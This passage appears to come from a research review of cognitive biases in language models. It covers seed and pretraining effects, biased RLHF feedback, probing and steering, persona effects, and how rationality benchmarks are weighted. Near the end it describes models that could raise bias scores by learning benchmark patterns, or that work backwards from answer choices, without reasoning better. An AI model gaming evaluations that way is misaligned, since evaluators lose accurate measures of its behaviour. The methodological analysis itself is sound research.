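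The random seed had a larger effect on bias scores than either the pretrained model or the instruction data. In the scores Itzhak and colleagues list for every model, 56 percent of the variance is between models that differ only in the seed, though they call this variation small. On the endowment effect, for example, T5 finetuned on Flan scored 0.34 with one seed, −0.37 with another and −0.51 with the third. The pretrained model accounts for 20 percent of the variance, the instruction data for 13 percent, and the particular combination of the two for 11 percent. Noise from the seeds inflates each of these three figures by about 7 points. After subtracting it, the pretrained model had roughly twice the influence of the data.

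Averaging the profiles across the three seeds removes some of this noise. The averaged profiles can then be compared with those of the two original chatbots, which their developers had finetuned. The average correlation between an original chatbot's profile and a retrained model's is 0.54 when they share a pretrained model and 0.30 when they don't. Sharing instruction data makes almost no difference (0.42 against 0.41).

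This is good evidence of stable profiles, but the differences between OLMo and T5 do not look like a general factor. The OLMo models scored higher on 14 of the 32 biases and the T5 models on 17, with one tie. On framing, the OLMo models averaged 0.50 and the T5 models 0.12, while on hindsight bias the averages were 0.07 and 0.24. Across all 32 biases, the averages were 0.03 and 0.06, so the two groups resemble T and U in the invented table. Pretraining affected many biases, but in different directions.

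A general factor could still exist, because OLMo and T5 might have similar levels of it. Two pretrained models are too few to estimate how biases correlate. They also differ in size, design and training text, so the experiment doesn't show which part of pretraining matters.

### Training on biased feedback

Many developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated what happens when those people are biased. For 29 of the biases in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, they paired a biased answer with an unbiased one and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Their main model, Mistral-7B, gave the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time before training and less than 2 percent of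 the time afterwards.

Here the common cause of the biases is the feedback used in training. If some companies collect more careful feedback than others, biases could correlate across models even if no shared mechanism inside the models links them.

Horter and colleagues also trained a version that gave less weight to a choice if another language model judged it likely to reflect a bias. This raised the share of unbiased answers to 68 percent. The 21 biases that the judge recognised best improved by more than 80 percentage points compared with unweighted training, while the 4 it recognised worst improved by at most 1 point. Training can therefore change some biases much more than others, as well as raise them together. Because the training data contained examples of every bias, the experiment can't show whether reducing one bias would have reduced the others.

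A better test is to train a model against one bias and measure the rest. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to avoid gender bias also reduced its bias on social dimensions absent from the training. This suggests a common cause, although the training may instead have taught the model a general procedure for avoiding stereotypes, unrelated to why it was biased before. Stereotypes are also quite different from judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk cost effects. A comparable experiment on judgment biases would train a model against anchoring alone, then test it on framing and sunk cost.

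### Looking for a shared mechanism

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues also looked for biases inside the network. Their four families of bias are:

- Judgment biases, such as anchoring and sunk cost effects.
- Information-processing biases, in which the form of information matters more than its content. The test was whether a model's choice depended on the order of two answers.
- Social biases, tested with questions that invite a stereotyped answer.
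- Response biases, such as a preference for the first option.

They tested the behaviour of GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but examined the activations of only Llama and Qwen. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

One behavioural result suggests that the biases have several causes. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts, then measured how often the models' answers matched their answers to the control prompt. Averaged over the three models, the match rate rose by 6.6 percentage points for framing but fell by 21.0 for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards. The instruction may also have changed answers for reasons unrelated to bias, and the match rate can't separate those changes from changes in bias.

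The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a prompt from a model's activations. The prompts came in pairs that described the same mental shortcut, with one prompt presenting it as reliable and the other as unreliable. On average, the probes distinguished the two with 99.8 percent accuracy for judgment biases, 98.2 percent for information processing, 93.9 percent for social biases and 99.2 percent for response biases.

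These results show only that activations correlate with prompts. The probes learned which instruction a prompt contained, not whether the model's answer was biased. In an earlier version of the experiment, only one prompt in each pair had a debiasing instruction, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate in the first layers. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were detecting surface wording. The new judgment probes may have the same problem, since their accuracy averaged 99.8 percent over all 80 layers and so must have been high in the first layers too.

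The probes also don't show whether the families share a representation, because each family had its own probe. To find out, researchers could train a probe on judgment prompts and test it on social ones. Huang and colleagues instead compared the directions associated with bias in Llama and Qwen and found them almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01 (1 would mean identical directions). This is unsurprising, since there is no reason to expect the internal coordinates of two separately trained networks to match.

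Steering, which changes the activations while the model is answering, can test for a cause. The researchers used

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the average difference between activations under the two kinds of prompt, and α is the strength of the intervention. Steering reduced bias by 26 to 32 percent at the best settings. Judgment and information-processing biases needed a larger α than social and response biases, so Huang and colleagues concluded that the biases form two clusters.

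They also steered each family with the directions learned from the others. A family's own direction lowered its bias score by 0.14 on average, and another family's direction lowered it by 0.13. Random directions worked about as well, so this is not strong evidence of a common cause. For judgment biases in Llama, the learned direction lowered the score by 0.121 and random directions by 0.111. The difference between learned and random directions was not significant in any of the eight comparisons, which covered four families in two models.

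Large disturbances of any kind therefore seem to reduce the share of answers that count as biased, possibly because the models were answering badly. In preliminary runs, their accuracy on ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" fell to zero when α was 1 or more, and the comparison with random directions used an α of 1.5. Llama kept its abilities on 25 benchmarks at an α of 0.1, but that lowered its bias scores by only 0.05 to 0.09. The steering results are thus poor evidence for either a common cause or two clusters.

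*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses causal tracing to find the parts of a network that anchoring depends on, and locates them mainly in the early layers. Tracing framing and sunk cost effects in the same models would show whether they depend on the same parts as anchoring.

### Assigned personalities

Giving a model a role in the prompt can also change its biases. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, told four models to adopt each of the five personality traits in Meyer and colleagues' study, and then the opposite of each. They measured eight biases, and the table shows four of these biases when the models had no assigned personality and when they were told to be agreeable. The decoy effect occurs when an inferior option draws choices toward a similar but better one. The risk aversion score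 is the change in risky choices between gain and loss wordings.

| Model | Anchoring | Decoy effect | Risk aversion | Status quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 → 0.11 | −0.39 → −0.07 | 0.54 → 0.44 | −0.10 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.24 → −0.26 | 0.13 → 0.06 | 0.43 → 0.21 | −0.32 → −0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.00 → −0.27 |

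Prompting for agreeableness lowered all four bias scores in Llama 3 8B, as a drop in general susceptibility would. But prompting for neuroticism raised the same model's anchoring score from 0.06 to 0.84 while lowering its decoy effect score from 0.10 to 0.02. The prompts clearly caused these changes, but apparently through several mechanisms.

The content of the personality may not matter much. In GPT-4o mini, all five personalities and their five opposites reduced the decoy effect and risk aversion. Both scores were unusually far from zero without a personality, so almost any change to the prompt might have brought them closer to zero.

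*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that personas also affect performance on tasks unrelated to them. Demographic personas cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game by up to 26.2 percent. A persona that changes a bias score may therefore be changing how well the model performs in general.

### Whether the trait belongs to the model or the role

He and Liu's published scores suggest that susceptibility depends more on the model than on the role it plays. If it depended on the model, models would keep the same order in every role, whereas if it depended on the role, an agreeable persona would have much the same effect in every model. For the four biases in the table, differences between models account for 35 to 63 percent of the variance, and differences between personalities (including no assigned personality) account for 8 to 19 percent. The remaining 26 to 52 percent comes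 from particular combinations of model and personality. With so few models, the personalities would account for slightly over 20 percent by chance, so there is no sign that any personality had a consistent effect across models.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, which covered 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, and seven small open models. They compared each model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and estimated how much that training strengthened or weakened each attribute's influence on the model's answers. They then used the pattern from one model to predict the effects of training in another. In 40 of 42 cases, this prediction was less accurate than assuming that training had changed every attribute's influence by the same factor. The questions concerned opinions,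 decisions and social judgments, not biases specifically.

Even within one model, a persona's effect depends on the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, a newly estimated pattern predicted answers better than the old one in all six models they tested. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier work in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in models' behaviour than the assigned persona did.

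A bias score therefore seems to describe a model in a particular role. This applies even to tests without a persona, because finetuning has already taught most chatbots to answer as a helpful assistant. Some differences between models hold across roles. Llama 3 70B had the lowest anchoring score with every personality that He and Liu gave to all four models, and GPT-4o always scored higher than GPT-4o mini. But Llama 3 8B had the second-highest score with no personality, the third-highest when it was extraverted or agreeable, and the highest when it was conscientious or neurotic.

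## Whether a general rationality score is a useful evaluation target

Several research groups have published overall ratings of rationality or bias resistance, although a bias score describes a model only in a particular role and setting. Companies could use such a rating to choose a model, and developers could train toward it. Whether they should do so depends on what goes into the rating and what they want the model to do.

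### What existing scores assume

*Rationality Check!*, the broadest attempt at a general rationality score, tested 20 models released between 2022 and 2024 in six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group cooperation. It converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

The psychology domain consists of self-description. Models rate their agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings", and they get a higher rationality score for reporting that they suppress their emotions. The cognitive science domain also uses some self-description, which can conflict with performance. Qwen2.5-32B scored a perfect 1.00 on a questionnaire about preferring analytical thinking (people scored 0.60). But it scored 0.50 on judging arguments by their logic instead of their believability (people scored 0.63) and 0.17 on revising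 conclusions given new information (people scored 0.56). A model that has learned to sound thoughtful will do well on such a questionnaire regardless of how well it reasons.

In the economics domain, models score higher for taking fewer risks and for perceiving more risk. The researchers define economic rationality as maximising utility, which both bold and cautious agents can do. The benchmark also treats low loss aversion as rational, which can require taking a risk. One question offers a coin toss that wins $80 or loses $50, for an average gain of $15. A model that always avoids risk will refuse the toss, so the same caution raises its score on the risk-taking measure and lowers its score on the loss-aversion measure.

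Refusing can also be costly. Someone who could afford 100 such tosses would gain $1,500 on average, with only about a 1 percent chance of losing money overall. A developer may still want a cautious model, particularly where a mistake could injure someone, but that is a policy about acceptable risk. The researchers describe the models as "overly concerned" with moral and health risks, yet their scoring rule counts this concern as rational.

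The game theory domain rewards defection in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate. The group domain rewards cooperation in an endlessly repeated version of the game. Theory supports both rules, because cooperation can be an equilibrium when there is no last round. But a model that cooperates out of habit will score low in the first domain and high in the second, and averaging the two scores will hide the habit. Most models scored below people in game theory and above them in the cooperation games. The researchers suggest that strategic games are too complex for most models, but a habit of cooperating could explain part of the pattern.

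BridgeAI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases* is a public leaderboard based on data from *The Bias is in the Details*. It gives each model one resistance score across eight biases, and readers can expand an entry to see how the score changes with prompt detail. Ranking models this way assumes that strong resistance to one bias, such as availability bias, compensates for weak resistance to another, such as framing.

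*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 elements, such as having transitive preferences, avoiding the sunk cost fallacy and finding the best response to an opponent. It includes questions for 49 of them, covering different subjects and 13 levels of difficulty. Users choose which elements count in a model's report card. One user might select medical decisions, while another might reward a model for matching human biases. The report card can also score a model by its worst subject, so a model with 90 percent accuracy in finance and 50 percent in medicine would get 50 percent.

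The best of the 14 models, GPT-4 Turbo, did very well up to level 5 and no better than guessing from level 9 onward. Those results are now out of date, but the design is still useful.

Even a report card can implicitly give some tests more weight than others. One of STEER's measures takes a model's accuracy, subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, and divides the result by that expected accuracy. A perfect score is therefore (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 on a two-option test but (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3 on a four-option test, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum. Averaging these scores would give four-option tests up to three times the influence of two-option tests.

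Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *STEER-ME* to 58 elements of reasoning about supply and demand, and warned that a single metric can give a skewed picture. Of the 27 models they tested, most of the large ones did badly on at least a few elements. The exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which had top performance on every element. When one model leads on every element, users will choose it however they weight the elements.

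### The case for a single score

The argument for training models toward one rationality score makes four claims:

1. Different biases share a cause.
2. The score captures that cause.
3. The score predicts a model's decisions in real use.
4. Raising the score improves those decisions.

A general rationality score is useful for choosing between finished models if it predicts their decisions, regardless of what causes their biases.

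The best reason to think that cognitive biases share a cause is that language models have so much in common. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, traces the biases partly to the human writing that models are trained on and partly to their design. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, which encourages order effects regardless of the training data. But features that all models share equally can't explain why some models are more biased than others. The differences between models also often vary with the type of question. More advanced models, for example, gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences.

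A general score could capture a shared cause even if that cause had little effect on any single bias. The average correlation in Malberg and colleagues' data was about 0.05. If one factor produced it, that factor would account for only 5 percent of the variance in a typical bias, but for 30 × 0.05/(1 + 29 × 0.05) = 61 percent of the variance in the sum of all 30. The factor may only be how strongly a model responds to any change in a prompt, rather than rationality. *Rationality Check!* also found positive correlations between most domains and attributes them partly to shared basic abilities. Larger models also scored higher, so the overall score may largely measure general ability.

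Evidence that a general rationality score predicts decisions comes mainly from studies of people, who tend to have worse finances the more biases they show. No published study appears to have tested whether an overall bias score predicts how well a language model makes decisions in real use. Xiao and Yu's results suggest it might not, because nearly all the models that were not affected by the order of evidence in a prompt became susceptible to it when they had to search.

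Gathering evidence may be partly a separate skill from interpreting it. Across eight models in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), extended reasoning reduced losses from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poor choices about what to sample by only 3.0 points.

Even a score with some predictive value would be a weak guide to a particular model's decisions. Suppose it correlated at 0.3 with the quality of real decisions, which is about how well the A-DMC predicts people's outcomes. A model scoring two standard deviations above average would then have an expected decision quality only 0.6 standard deviations above average.

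*Debias It Yourself* gives some support to the claim that raising the score helps, because all five ways of training a model against gender bias also reduced other social biases. But Huang and colleagues found that a debiasing instruction improved scores by 40.5 points on response bias and 5.9 on social bias, while worsening them by 4.4 on judgment biases and 1.1 on information processing. The four changes average to a gain of about 10 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the decline in judgment.

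Improvements may also fail to last or may worsen performance on other tasks. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, biases that developers reduce in one context often return in another. When Huang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-72B away from judgment biases, its performance on ordinary benchmarks fell by up to 19 percentage points.

Some fixes are specific to one bias. Kraishan added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and anchoring fell on all five items that tested it, although five items were too few for statistical significance. There is no obvious reason why restating numbers would reduce sunk cost effects.

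### Averages need weights

An average across biases can be useful even if the biases have no common cause, but its weights need a justification. A consumer price index weights goods and services by how much households spend on them. A bias index should likewise weight each bias by how often it would affect decisions in a particular use and how much harm it would do.

Two models from Xiao and Yu's study show how much the weights matter. The table gives their scores, in percentage points, for anchoring on the first search result, persisting after failed searches (sunk cost) and following a user's wrong suggestion (confirmation). Higher scores are worse.

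| Measure | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Sunk cost | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Confirmation | 21.5 | 42.0 |
| Equal weights | 29 | 31 |
| 80% anchoring, 10% each for the others | 55 | 41 |
| 80% confirmation, 10% each for the others | 24 | 39 |

With equal weights, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.5 have about the same average score, but the average doesn't show which model is safer for a particular company. If a company's staff research unfamiliar topics and have no theory of their own, it should worry most about misleading search results, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the safer choice. If the users are analysts who usually arrive with a theory, MiniMax M2.5 is safer.

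Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than Qwen3-Next on all three measures, so it ranks as less biased under any set of positive weights.

An equally weighted score depends on how researchers happened to divide up the tests. *Rationality Check!* calculates its cognitive science score as a plain average of 17 scales. One tests deductive reasoning with 100 questions. Another measures the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. It appears to have only two questions, since all six models in a comparison scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. If so, one more right answer on that scale would raise the overall score as much as 50 more on the deductive test.

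Scales on which models differ more have more effect on the ranking. Scores for open-minded thinking ranged only from 0.71 to 0.79 across the same six models, so this scale could hardly change their order. Illusion of control scores ranged from 0 to 1. A user who wanted both scales to influence the ranking equally would have to adjust for this difference in spread.

### When the score becomes a target

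A model may do well on a bias test because it has already seen the questions. *Rationality Check!* tested for this by changing names and numbers in three well-known tests. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model must say when it covered half the lake. The changed version used 24 days instead of 48. Most models' scores barely changed, and the paper concluded that familiarity had little effect. However, a model that had learned to subtract one day would get both versions right. The published scores are all multiples of 1/17, so the check probably used only 17 questions.

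Generating new questions is a better safeguard. In *STEER-ME*, Raman and colleagues used a language model to rewrite handwritten templates for new subjects and points of view, and a program to fill in the numbers. Developers can't train a model on questions that don't exist yet, but the model could still learn the pattern behind the templates. Some of the tested models also worked backwards from the answer choices instead of solving the problem, which open-ended questions would prevent.

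Training on a benchmark's patterns could raise a model's score without making it more rational. A model could learn to ignore the anchoring questions in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, which all follow one design, and still let an old share price influence its valuation of a company. To detect this, evaluators need to keep some test designs private, not just some questions.

A model can also overcorrect for the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a project that needs another $2 million and will then earn $5 million. The company should finish it, because the remaining cost is less than the return. But if the right answer to every sunk cost item in a test is to abandon the project, a model can get a perfect score by always abandoning projects. The test also needs items where continuing is right for reasons unrelated to the money already spent.

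A model can also overcorrect for base-rate neglect. Suppose a group has 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a description is four times as likely to be true of an engineer as of a lawyer. The odds that a person who fits the description is an engineer are 4 × (30/70), or 12 to 7, which is a probability of about 63 percent. A model that has learned only that people neglect base rates might ignore the description and answer 30 percent.

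Scoring rules can encourage overcorrection if they treat a lower signed score as better. Kraishan found that as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reasoned for longer, their signed scores moved slightly further from the human direction, but the size of their bias did not reliably fall. A target should instead reward scores close to zero, whether positive or negative.

Rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good judgment also carries risks. Xiao and Yu tested instructions meant to make agents examine evidence against a suggested answer. In some cases the agents opened more of that evidence but became less accurate, and in others they became more accurate while opening little more of it. Training agents to open more opposing documents could therefore make their answers worse.

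### Advisers and simulated respondents

Even a perfect measure of rationality would be the wrong target for some uses. In the disease problem, people chose the certain option 63 percentage points more often when the wording concerned lives saved than when it concerned deaths. A model that advises people should show no difference, but one that simulates survey respondents should show a difference of about 63 points, so 0 and 100 would both be poor results for the simulation. If a model's bias is b and the human bias is h, the error is |b| for an adviser and |b − h| for a simulated respondent.

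*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested how well models simulate particular people. The data came from 2,058 Americans who had answered hundreds of questions about themselves and completed 16 classic bias tasks and a pricing study. Six models received each person's profile and answered the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

The twins' answers were between 68 and 72 percent accurate, but their correlations with the real people's answers on individual items were mostly below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations were no higher than random answers could produce. Accuracy can exceed correlation in this way because a twin that always gives the most common answer will often be right without capturing how people differ. On a task about predicting random outcomes, for example, every model chose the best strategy, while only 30 percent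 of people did. The twins were still about 76 percent accurate, presumably because most people choose the likelier outcome most of the time.

The twins were also too rational as a group. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample. In a vaccine scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse vaccination because they would rather risk harm through inaction than through action. Refusal rates ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 percent for the five models whose figures Zhang and Ma report. After seeing an anchor, Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases. This is good for an adviser, but it makes the model useless for studying how anchors affect people who don't know the answer.

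This excess rationality was uneven. All six models reproduced the conjunction error in the Linda problem, but in five of them the sunk cost effect was the reverse of the human one. Making the twins more or less rational overall would not bring both results in line with human behavior. Zhang and Ma suggest that training models to give helpful, correct answers may suppress intuitive responses, in which case raising a rationality score could make models worse at simulating people.

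Training on human data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, the Centaur models, fine-tuned on human behavioural data, performed near chance. They did no better than comparable Llama models, and their strategies were very different from people's.

### Choosing what to report

The safest default is to report each bias separately, with its size, direction and margin of error, and with results from more than one test design and setting. For a search agent, the tests should include some in which the model has to find the evidence itself. Evaluators should also publish the control answers and how often the model declined to answer.

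A domain score is reasonable when several tests cover related errors and rank models similarly. Probability and logic are the most promising candidates, since errors in them are moderately correlated in people. If six such tests had an average correlation of 0.25 across models, their shared variance would make up about 67 percent of the variance in their sum. With an average correlation of 0.05, it would make up only 24 percent, so evaluators should report the tests separately. They should also check that the domain score predicts something ordinary ability benchmarks do not.

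A single score is useful for choosing between models for one specified use. A company that wants a model to assess suppliers could weight framing and anchoring heavily, because suppliers choose how to present their prices and delivery records. It should set the weights before seeing the results and check whether other reasonable weights would change its choice. It should also set a limit for any bias that could do serious harm, so that good scores elsewhere can't compensate for it. Finally, it should test the leading models on past supplier decisions, presenting the same facts in different ways to see whether their recommendations change.
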